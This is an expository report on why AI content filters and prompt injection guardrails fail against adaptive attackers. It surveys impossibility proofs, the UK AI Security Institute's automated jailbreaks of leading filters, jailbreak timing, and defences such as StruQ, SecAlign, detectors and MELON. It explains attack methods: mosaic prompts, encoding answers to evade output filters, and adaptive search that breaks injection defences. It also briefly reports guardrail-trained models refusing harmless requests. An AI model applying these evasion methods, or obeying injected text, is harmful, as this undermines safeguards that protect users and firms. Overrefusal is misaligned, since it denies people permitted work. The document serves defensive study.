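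Filters also complicate the checks described in earlier sections. A hash of the weights would be the same for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so it couldn't show which set of filters a customer has. Filters can make test results ambiguous too. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. Anthropic says it tells users whenever a request falls back, so a firm considering such a model can run its own typical tasks and count how often the weaker model answers.

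## Why do content filters fail against attackers who adapt?

Better filters make attacks take longer, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. This is partly because of how content filters work, so a larger budget or more training data can reduce the problem but not remove it.

### A boundary learned from examples

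A trained filter's threshold divides all possible texts into those it blocks and those it allows. The training examples determine where the boundary lies, but far from any example its position is largely an accident of training, so the filter allows some harmful texts.

A static test set can easily miss the wordings that get past a filter. Suppose there are a million ways to word a forbidden request, and a filter blocks 99.9% of them. A tester who tries 500 wordings at random has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of seeing the filter block them all. An attacker needs to find only one of the 1,000 wordings that still get through.

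When developers learn of a wording that gets past the filter, they can add it to the training data and retrain. This closes one gap but also changes how the filter treats other wordings, which may open new gaps. Lowering the threshold for blocking closes more gaps at once, but it also blocks more harmless requests. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) observes that developers who want to stop powerful attacks often overcorrect in this way.

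A content filter can't detect intentions, so when attackers and honest users word a request identically, it must either block the honest users or let the attackers through.

### Information from every verdict

An attacker can see when a filter blocks a request. Each verdict gives the attacker at most one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Twenty such answers are enough to identify one possibility among a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) if each question halves the remaining possibilities. An attacker's questions are rarely that informative, so real attacks need many more.

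The defender can reduce this leak by hiding the filter's confidence score, but can't stop it entirely. Hiding the verdict is much harder, because a user can usually tell a refusal from a useful answer.

### A filter that understands less than the model

A filter checks every request, so it has to take little compute. Developers therefore often use a smaller model than the one it protects, and the smaller model may not be able to process everything the larger one can. For example, the company assistant might read a supplier's email in a language that its filter handles too poorly to judge the content.

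This gap can grow when a firm upgrades its model but keeps the old filter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) warns that this can make a more capable model easier to attack. A probe narrows the gap because it uses the main model's own activations, but it can still misread them.

### Harmless parts, harmful whole

Most filters judge one request, one answer or one conversation at a time. Suppose an assistant may give a team's total pay but must not reveal anyone's salary. An employee who learns the total before and after a colleague joined can subtract one from the other to find the colleague's salary, if nothing else changed. Neither answer breaks the rule, so a filter that checks each one separately would correctly allow both.

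*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls attacks of this type mosaic prompts and points out that each function in a piece of ransomware can be ordinary code. But the attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, so the attack helps an expert more than a beginner.

### What Glukhov and colleagues proved

Besides describing mosaic prompts, Glukhov and colleagues asked whether a perfect filter could exist. They distinguished filters that check a text's form, for example against a list of banned words, from filters that check its meaning. Their two main results are about filters that check meaning.

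Their first result applies Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves in a permitted way, unless the rule permits all behaviour or none. A filter that has to judge whether any given code is malicious faces this limit. However, the theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. Antivirus companies have always worked under this limit, and their products are useful but miss some malware.

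Their second result does apply to texts of limited length. It rests on three assumptions:

1. The model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user describes.
2. The user may know a code that the filter doesn't.
3. If a text is forbidden, a coded version of it is also forbidden for anyone who can decode it.

Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts up to length n, and P the set of texts the filter permits. Under these assumptions, the only possibilities are

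P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ,

so the filter has to block everything or allow everything.

Suppose a model can give only four answers, A, B, C and D, and that C and D are forbidden. A user might know a code that swaps A with C and B with D, so an output of A could be either a plain A or a coded C. A filter that must block every forbidden answer, even in code, has to block A and B too.

Commercial filters aim for a lower standard than this one, which the proof doesn't address. They block answers that look harmful and accept some misses. The result also covers only filters that read the answer alone. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't hold for a filter that sees both request and answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, because the request may reveal how the answer is encoded. They also leave out filters that read a model's internal states. Many models in 2023 made mistakes even in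 arithmetic, so the first assumption was doubtful for them, but a model that can run code meets it more easily.

Glukhov and colleagues also consider an extreme case in which the filter permits only two different answers. Each answer can still carry one bit of a forbidden text if the input filter doesn't stop the request. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 answers. An attacker could extract the text in principle, but only through a long series of strange requests, which someone watching the account could notice.

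Glukhov and colleagues conclude that filtering is a security problem that better machine learning cannot solve. They recommend established measures such as user monitoring and access control, which limits what each user or data source can reach.

### Puzzles that a fast filter can't solve

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies the gap in computing power between a model and its filter. Its main theorem uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve.

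To make a puzzle, someone multiplies two secret primes p and q to get n, then picks a number r and a number of steps t. The solution is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

the remainder after dividing r^(2ᵗ) by n. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square r t times in sequence, and extra processors don't help. The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut by first computing

e = 2ᵗ mod (p − 1)(q − 1),

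and then r^e mod n, which gives the same solution. With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times, dropping multiples of 77 along the way, and arrives at 16. The maker finds that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and 2⁴ = 16. With a much larger t, the solver might need hours, while the maker still finishes almost at once.

In the proof, an attacker uses the solution to a puzzle as a key to encrypt a forbidden instruction. The encrypted message looks like random digits. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random digits to choose between possible words, and the attacker gives it the encrypted message instead. The resulting prompt looks just like an innocent one. Ball and colleagues construct a model that recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the model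 finishes before it could solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

The theorem shows only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues admit that theirs may be contrived, and the proof gives no reason to think that any commercial model unpacks prompts in this way. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and that the filter has much less computing time than the model. Ball and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that a firm with a filter as powerful as its model could use the filter instead of the model, and would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe. This is reasonable for everyday use, but a firm might still pay for an equally large filter when a mistake would have serious consequences.

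The other results cover stronger filters, but need further conditions:

| Type of filter | What Ball and colleagues proved | What the proof requires |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter much faster than the model | For some model, it can't tell harmful prompts from innocent ones | Secure time-lock puzzles; a specially built model |
| Any efficient input filter, even a slower one | The same | Standard encryption; a model that cooperates with the attacker through a key |
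| Any efficient output filter, even one slower than the model | It can't tell harmful answers from safe ones | Secure time-lock puzzles; a specially built model and a specially built definition of harm |
| Filter that rewrites prompts | For some model, harmful prompts survive the rewriting | A watermark (hidden mark in text) that survives the same rewriting |

In the result on output filters, neither the model nor the filter can check whether an answer is harmful, because the harm appears only when someone acts on it. Ball and colleagues imagine a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. This setting describes some real harms well, but it doesn't fit a request for a known weapon recipe, because an expert can recognize the recipe on sight.

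Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside a model can make it safe, and that intelligence can't be separated from judgment. Their theorems prove something narrower, that no single filtering method works for every possible model. The theorems don't show how often a particular filter fails on a particular model, or how much an attack costs. Ball and colleagues answer the objection that their model is artificial by noting that people also regarded a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as a theoretical curiosity, until thieves used it to steal over $60 million in 2016.

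A vendor therefore can't back up a promise to buyers that its filter will stop every attack on any model. Experiments are needed to measure how much harder a filter makes attacks.

### An automated attack on leading filters

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had succeeded against two leading filters, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. The only feedback the attack used was whether each attempt was blocked.

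The institute tested the attack on biological misuse questions that its researchers had not used to develop it. It scored each answer against a rubric of specific technical details, so the percentages are rubric scores, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5 input filter |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 25.5%, or 68% with basic prompting strategies | 75.6% |
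| Best score in 50 attempts per question | 39.9%, or 80.4% with the same strategies | 94.3% |
| Queries needed | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Approximate cost | $330 | $210 |

Without the attack, the average score against Anthropic's filters was zero. Human attackers had spent more than 3,700 hours on the same defence and found only one fully successful attack. Anthropic confirmed that the new attack would have qualified as a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty.

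The cost of a few hundred dollars leaves out most of the effort. The institute's researchers spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Anthropic's filters are meant to stop less skilled people with less time. The institute also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. An ordinary customer who set off so many alarms would probably have lost access long before the attack succeeded.

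### Monitoring across many requests

The institute's researchers doubt that better classifiers alone can stop this type of attack. They recommend monitoring whole batches of traffic for suspicious patterns, because an attacker who learns from the filter's decisions has to send it a large number of queries.

Monitoring of this kind can catch attackers even if the filter is wrong about individual requests. If a filter has a false positive rate of 0.05%, a user who sends 1,000 harmless requests will set off 0.5 false alarms on average. If the alarms are independent, the chance of five or more is about one in 5,800. An account with fifty alarms in 1,000 requests therefore deserves attention, even if nobody can tell which of the fifty were attacks.

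In practice, false alarms cluster among certain users. A chemist who asks about toxic compounds all day will set off many more than an accountant, so a fixed limit on alarms would ban legitimate users. An attacker can also use several accounts, so the monitor has to detect similar activity across them. And if anyone can download the filter, an attacker can practise on a private copy, where the monitor can't count the alarms.

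Monitoring also requires the provider to keep customers' data. Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition of using Claude Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this hurt its relations with customers. A firm that handles confidential contracts may hesitate to accept it.

The institute shared its findings with both companies before publication, and both have since developed defences against this particular attack.

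### How long a jailbreak takes

The institute also tracks how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts as successful if it reliably extracts forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The clearest sign of progress comes from two leading models released six months apart. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but they needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than most other kinds of misuse.

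Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, gives further comparisons:

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, for biological misuse | 10 minutes for the earlier model | More than 7 hours for the later model |
| Type of request, for one model | About 10 minutes for other harmful content | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
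| Developer, for recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The time varies about 30-fold with the type of request and about 10-fold between developers, compared with about 40-fold over the six months, so a firm can't judge a model's filters by its release date alone. A model's general ability is also a weak predictor of its robustness. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes most of the improvement to developers' deliberate investment in extra classifiers and training.

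Open-weight models have improved much less. Anyone who downloads one can switch off a separate filter and easily remove the model's trained refusals, and the developer can't fix a weakness in copies that people already have.

The latest figures, from 2026, show no clear further rise in the time needed to find a jailbreak. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express, also gives about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot and describes the forbidden content as hacking tips. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, as cited by CNAS, reports that the institute's experts developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks with tools within days. A list of posts by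 the institute's red team, which runs to November 23, 2026, includes no newer comparison of jailbreak times.

These figures do not necessarily mean that progress has stopped. The six hours spent on GPT-5.5 went on cybersecurity and the seven hours in the earlier test on biology, so the two aren't directly comparable. The attackers have also changed, and a team with better methods that still needs six hours is facing a stronger filter than before. Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defences improve. He calls the time taken a rough metric. It measures expert effort, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer.

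### The June 2026 suspension

The dispute that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 was partly about which jailbreaks matter. The US government had learned of a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and its export controls led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone. The Week's *US order to restrict Claude backfires* (2026) attributes the export control directive to the Commerce Department. The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, and covered even the company's foreign employees. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, ran a script that checked his access every minute and found that he lost it at 9:59 p.m. that evening.

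Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which broadly bypass the safeguards and unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities, from narrow ones, which extract some information in specific circumstances. Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing before the launch had turned up no universal jailbreak, and that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow ones. It had tried to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce and to catch the rest through monitoring.

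By this standard, Anthropic considered the reported jailbreak too minor to justify a recall. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases of leading models.

The government's reasoning is harder to assess. Anthropic said that the directive gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Willison quotes an Axios report that said one way to end the dispute was for Anthropic to ensure its models couldn't be jailbroken, though this might be impossible. Even a narrow jailbreak would fail that standard.

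At Anthropic's request, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report behind the directive. She said the company wasn't paying her. In passages Willison quotes, she says the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or deliberately planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris considered this normal defensive work and argued that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. The harmful and harmless requests here overlap almost completely, which may explain why Anthropic's new classifier also flagged routine coding more often.

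How broadly a jailbreak works is a better measure of its danger in some fields than in others. A beginner trying to make a biological weapon gains little from a jailbreak that works for only one of the many steps. In cybersecurity, a single serious vulnerability in widely used software can cause great damage, so even a narrow jailbreak could be dangerous. The stronger part of Anthropic's defence is therefore that this jailbreak revealed nothing new.

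It is also unclear how broad a jailbreak must be to count as universal. The institute's experts developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it within days, yet Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal one. Both can be true if the institute's jailbreak covered too few kinds of request, but Anthropic did not say how many would be enough. For its earlier bug bounty, it had set the threshold at ten questions before anyone began. Anthropic also rejected a hacker's claim, made soon after the launch, to have jailbroken the model with prompts alone, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

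When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a framework it had been developing with partner organisations to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Agreed ratings would give developers and governments a common measure for the next dispute, especially if someone other than the developer assigned them.

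## How do prompt injection guardrails work?

A prompt injection guardrail has to stop a company's AI assistant from obeying, for example, an email that tells it to forward a contract. A content filter can miss this email because it looks for forbidden material, and the email may contain none.

### No boundary between instructions and data

The assistant's model receives the system prompt, the employee's request and the supplier's emails as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts each new token from all the tokens before it. Developers usually put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too. Training has made the model likely to follow instructions, and nothing in the way it predicts tokens prevents it from following an instruction in an email.

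*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of flaw back to early payphones, which signalled the end of a call by sending a 2600 Hz tone over the same line as the caller's voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced that tone, so callers could use it to phone for free. Telephone companies eventually fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel.

Programmers prevent SQL injection, in which a database runs typed text as a command, in a similar way. For a page that looks up a supplier's orders, they write a parameterised query, which has a placeholder for the supplier's name:

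`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE supplier = ?`

The code sends the name separately from the template. The database takes instructions only from the template and treats the name as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. The article argues that language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. A database handles the two differently, so programmers can enforce the separation, but a language model only predicts the next token. Detectors, special training and marked-up data are all attempts to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it, so prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated".

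David C's NCSC article suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its own greater ones. For example, a stranger who can't read a firm's contracts or send email from an employee's account might trick an assistant that can do both. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the article calls language models "inherently confusable". It therefore advises firms to make attacks less likely, limit the damage they can do, and avoid using language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

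This argument is about how current models work and does not prove anything about every possible model. It is compatible with the very low attack success rates some developers now report. Training can make a model extremely unlikely to follow instructions in an email, but a parameterised query prevents injection for every input because of how the database processes it.

### An ordinary request from the wrong person

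A content filter can often identify a recipe for a chemical weapon from the text alone, because the recipe is dangerous whoever writes it. An injected instruction, however, may be harmless in itself. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account. The assistant should carry out the request if it comes from the user, but the same sentence may be an attack if it appears in a document the assistant is reading.

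Even knowing where an instruction came from isn't enough to tell whether it is an attack. A supplier might write, "Please send the signed contract to our new legal department." The supplier means this for the employee, and a good summary would mention it. A detector that flags every request would remove this email and many other legitimate ones, since business emails often contain requests. But if the assistant sends the contract without asking the employee, the result is the same as in an attack. Hines and colleagues call this an accidental injection.

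A detector needs information about who wrote the text, whom it addresses and what the user has asked for, but many detectors receive only the text. Chen and colleagues point out that jailbreak filters can't solve this problem either, because an injected instruction can be as innocent as giving a job applicant's CV a high score.

### What AgentDojo measures

Many early tests of guardrails checked only whether a model printed a particular word when a document contained an instruction to print it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more realistic test, in which agents work with simulated email, calendars, Slack channels, bank accounts and travel bookings. It has 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending a security code to a stranger. Combining the tasks and goals within each environment gives 629 test cases.

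AgentDojo reports three numbers:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack
- utility under attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without any malicious side effects
- targeted attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met

Ordinary code decides each case by checking the agent's answer and what changed in the simulated accounts, so an injection can't fool the grader.

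Interpreting these results requires three numbers, which are the attack success rate and the shares of users' tasks completed with and without an attack. In the original tests, attacks on Command R+ succeeded in only about 1% of cases, but the model also completed only 25% of users' tasks. It was too weak to carry out many instructions from either users or attackers. GPT-4o completed 69% of tasks without an attack and 50% under attack. The paper gives GPT-4o's attack success rate as 47.7% in one table and 57.7% in another.

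### Marking the untrusted text

The simplest guardrails change only the prompt. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested three versions of one such method, which they called spotlighting. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the untrusted text. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words. Encoding rewrites the whole text in a standard code such as base64, which capable models can read. In each version, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

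Datamarking would turn the sentence "Delivery is on Tuesday" in a supplier's email into "Delivery^is^on^Tuesday" before it reaches the company assistant. An instruction in the same email to forward a contract would also be marked, but the employee's request would not. Because the marks run through the whole text, the model is less likely to lose track of the source than if a single symbol marked the start.

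Hines and colleagues claimed that spotlighting reduced attack success from over 50% to below 2%. They tested it on 1,000 synthetic documents, each written to make the model reply with a single keyword. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on a summarizing task, a warning in the prompt had almost no effect on the attack success rate, and delimiters roughly halved it. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% for summaries and 8% for answering questions, and encoding to 0% and 1.8%. But GPT-3.5-Turbo did ordinary tasks much worse on encoded text, so Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for the most capable models.

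It is unclear whether the marks work by indicating where text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests in which Google inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email. The markers seemed to work mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical attack phrases, which made the model less likely to recognize those phrases as instructions. This explanation may not fully apply to the original datamarking method, which puts marks between words instead of splitting them.

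Another prompting method repeats the user's request after each tool result. After the assistant fetches the emails, its code would add "Summarize this week's emails from the supplier" again, so that the model reads the employee's instruction last. In AgentDojo, this lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 27.8% and raised benign utility from 69.0% to 85.5%, probably because the reminder also kept the agent on task. Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that it would withstand an attacker who expected it.

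### Training the model to ignore data

A developer can also train the model to treat instructions differently depending on where they appear. In StruQ, a front end puts the developer's prompt and the data in separate sections, divided by reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. Chen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on examples in this format. Half of the examples are normal, and most of the rest have an extra instruction in the data section that the correct answer ignores.

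For the company assistant, one training example might combine a request for a summary with an email that also asks for a poem. The correct answer would be the summary alone. After many such examples, the model should also ignore an email's request to forward a contract, even though it never saw that request in training.

StruQ only partly resembles a parameterised query, which Chen and colleagues present as its counterpart. Its front end keeps the prompt and the data separate, but the model then reads both together and relies on its training to ignore instructions in the data.

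The StruQ paper tested two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, on 208 samples from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The injection told the model to print a certain word. StruQ reduced the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2% or less. Attacks that another language model wrote for each sample succeeded 9% of the time against Llama-7B and 36% against Mistral-7B. Attacks that a program optimized using the model's own weights succeeded 58% of the time against Llama-7B and 56% against Mistral-7B. The quality of the models' ordinary answers hardly changed.

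Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that StruQ's training is incomplete. It makes the right answer more likely, but a language model has so many possible answers that this barely affects the probability of the wrong one. SecAlign trains on both. For an input x that contains an injection, let y₁ be the answer to the real request and y₂ the answer to the injected one. The training minimizes

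−log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] ),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y, π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression falls when the right answer gains probability relative to the starting model or the wrong one loses it. In the example above, the model learns to prefer the summary to the poem. No person has to label the answers, because both come from an existing dataset.

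SecAlign also had 0% attack success against handwritten attacks on the same 208 samples. The difference appeared with the strongest optimized attacks:

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

These results are impressive, especially since SecAlign didn't reduce the quality of either model's ordinary answers. But the test counted an attack as successful only if the answer began with the target word, so a model that completed the user's task first and then obeyed the injection would have passed. For example, an assistant with tools might write a good summary and then send the contract.

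OpenAI's version has more levels. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks system prompts above users' messages, and users' messages above text from tools. If the firm's system prompt forbids sending contracts outside the company, neither the employee nor an email can override it. If the employee asks for a reply in Spanish, the model should comply, because the request doesn't conflict with a higher-ranking instruction. When instructions conflict, the training teaches the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if it can't proceed.

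Wallace and colleagues applied this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo and tested it on public benchmarks and their own. They reported that resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, and that resistance to jailbreaks, which they had left out of the training, improved by over 30%. Other researchers have since added levels, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five.

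A firm that rents a model can't do this training itself, so it relies on its provider to do it. It can still add prompting or a separate detector.

### Detectors

A detector is a classifier that scores how likely each piece of outside text is to contain an injection. If a supplier's email scored above the threshold, the assistant's code could drop it or stop and ask the employee. Widely used open detectors include Meta's Prompt Guard, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard. Cloud providers also sell detection services, such as Google Cloud's Model Armor.

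Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (2025) combines the second version of Prompt Guard with a component that checks the agent's written reasoning for signs that untrusted text has influenced it. The paper claims the combination is more resilient than existing systems.

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced PIGuard, then called InjecGuard, to address a common fault in detectors. Detectors learn that words such as "ignore" often appear in attacks, so they flag harmless questions, such as whether a programmer can ignore a warning. Li and Liu used a language model and human reviewers to write 339 harmless test sentences containing such words. The open detectors they tested classified fewer than 60% of the sentences correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

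To reduce this bias, they ran their detector on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They then generated 1,000 harmless examples containing those tokens and added them to the training data. They claimed an average accuracy of over 83% across harmless inputs, attacks from the PINT and BIPIA benchmarks, and their trigger-word sentences.

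Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found that such scores do little to predict how a detector will behave in an agent. Liu ran the correct tool calls for the tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, and saved the results. None of these results contained an attack, so any alarm they triggered was a false positive. Liu then added known attacks and measured how many each detector caught at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives. The table gives the results for four of the fifteen detectors, including one that Horizon-Labs trained on inputs for agents.

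| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged, default threshold | AgentDojo tasks blocked, default threshold | Attacks caught in AgentDojo | Attacks caught in τ-bench | Attacks caught in BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
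| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard detected nearly every attack in BIPIA, but its training data contained 1,116 inputs from that benchmark. It had not been trained on the specific attacks in Liu's test, although they came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of text. In AgentDojo, it gave the highest possible attack score to a message confirming a password change. Field labels and punctuation seem to have caused this error, since removing the labels cut its false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% in a related test.

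The choice of threshold explains why Protect AI's detector looked effective in one study and ineffective in another. Debenedetti and colleagues found that it reduced attack success in AgentDojo to about 8%, but at its default threshold it also blocked a lot of harmless work. When Liu set the threshold high enough to avoid most false alarms, the detector caught almost no attacks.

The study is a single-author preprint. Liu used an AI assistant to write the code and draft the text, but the scripts are public. The study doesn't cover commercial services such as Model Armor. It uses only fixed attacks from public benchmarks, and Liu expects lower detection rates against attackers who adapt to a detector.

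False alarms add up in an agent because a single task can involve many checks. If the alarms are independent, the formula for repeated attack attempts also applies here, with p as the false positive rate and k as the number of checks. AgentDojo tasks produce about 3.5 tool results on average. At Protect AI's false positive rate of 30.1%, the formula predicts that about 71% of tasks would fail, close to the 69.1% that Liu measured. Even at a rate of 1%, an assistant that reads 20 emails for one summary would have an 18% chance of a false alarm. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) points out that attack success rates don't reflect false alarms at all.

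Detectors can also be given the user's request, which might help them recognize injections. Liu gave two general-purpose language models the request along with each tool result, and asked whether the result contained instructions for the assistant to do something else. The models caught between 54% and 78% of attacks in the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best specialized detector. They were especially poor at detecting injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question, although a different prompt might have helped.

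### Hidden checks

A hidden check looks for an injection's effect on a model instead of its wording. One kind tests the supplier's email on a separate model. The code gives this model the email and a trivial secret task, such as repeating a random word. The model should repeat the word if the email only provides information, but if the email contains an instruction, the model may follow that instead and omit the word. The check flags the email if the word is missing.

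Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, trained a checking model against an opponent that tries to evade it. In simplified form, the training solves

min over θ, max over x, of L(θ, x),

where θ stands for the checking model's weights, x for an injected input and L for the size of the model's error. The training alternates between finding an injection that the model handles badly and adjusting the weights to handle it better. The paper claims effective detection of both existing and adaptive attacks on several benchmark datasets and models.

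*MELON* (2025) runs the assistant twice:

1. The normal run receives the employee's request and the emails, and proposes tool calls.
2. The masked run receives the same emails, but with a neutral task in place of the employee's request.
3. The code compares the tool calls from the two runs.

The neutral task normally needs no tools, so if both runs propose sending a contract to the same outside address, the idea must have come from the emails. The code raises an alarm when the similarity between a call from the normal run and any call the masked run has proposed so far exceeds a threshold. It keeps the masked run's earlier calls because an injection may take effect at different steps in the two runs.

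MELON is subtitled a provable defence, but it relies on an injected instruction having a similar effect with and without the user's request. It also compares only tool calls, so it would miss an attack that only biases the agent's answer. Debenedetti and colleagues mention one such attack, in which a hotel listing persuades an agent to recommend that hotel every time.

The check can also block an action the user wanted. Suppose an employee tells the assistant to send a supplier whatever document the supplier's email asks for. The masked run might propose the same action based on the email alone, and the check would then block it.

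### Delay and lost usefulness

The four approaches add very different amounts of work. A specially trained model needs no extra check when it runs. Marking makes the text longer, and base64 encoding adds about a third to its length in characters. A small detector is quick, but it has to finish before the agent can use each tool result, so a task with ten steps means ten waits. MELON roughly doubles the number of calls to the main model. The two runs can happen at the same time, which limits the delay but doesn't reduce the cost of the extra calls.

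Guardrails can also make the assistant less useful when there is no attack. Wallace and colleagues found that their trained models sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests, which they expected to fix with more data. For web pages and other tool results, they simplified the problem by treating every instruction as one to ignore. That is sensible when the assistant is summarizing supplier emails, but it would get in the way if an employee asked it to complete a supplier's form by following the form's directions.

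Newer tests are designed to measure this loss. *StepGuard* (2026) uses AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, programming and everyday tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful. A guardrail that makes an agent ignore everything it reads could appear safe in AgentDojo but leave many of these tasks unfinished.

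## How do prompt injection guardrails hold up against adaptive attackers?

Prompt injection guardrails that stop nearly every attack in a static test set usually fail against attackers who target the guardrail itself. The strongest models of 2026 resist such attackers much better than those of 2025, but people and programs that keep trying still get through in some situations.

"Adaptive" can mean two things in these tests. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who know how a defence works from attackers who try repeatedly and learn from each result, though one attacker can do both.

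### Twelve defences under attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on ten defences against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. For each defence, they picked the attacks they thought most likely to succeed.

A search program attacked most of the injection defences. One language model writes eight injections, and a second scores each from 1 to 10 based on the defended agent's response. The first model then sees a selection of earlier attempts with their scores and writes eight more, up to about 800 in total. The scenarios were 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo, the simulated office environment.

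Against the other defences, they mainly used reinforcement learning, which changes the attacking model's weights so that it produces more of the attacks that score well. They also ran an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants wrote injections for 40 challenges. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls before trying again.

| Defence | Success of static attacks | Success of adaptive search |
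|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; repeating the user's request | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, a large open model with SecAlign training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI's detector | 15% | 90% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | 23% | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the defence |

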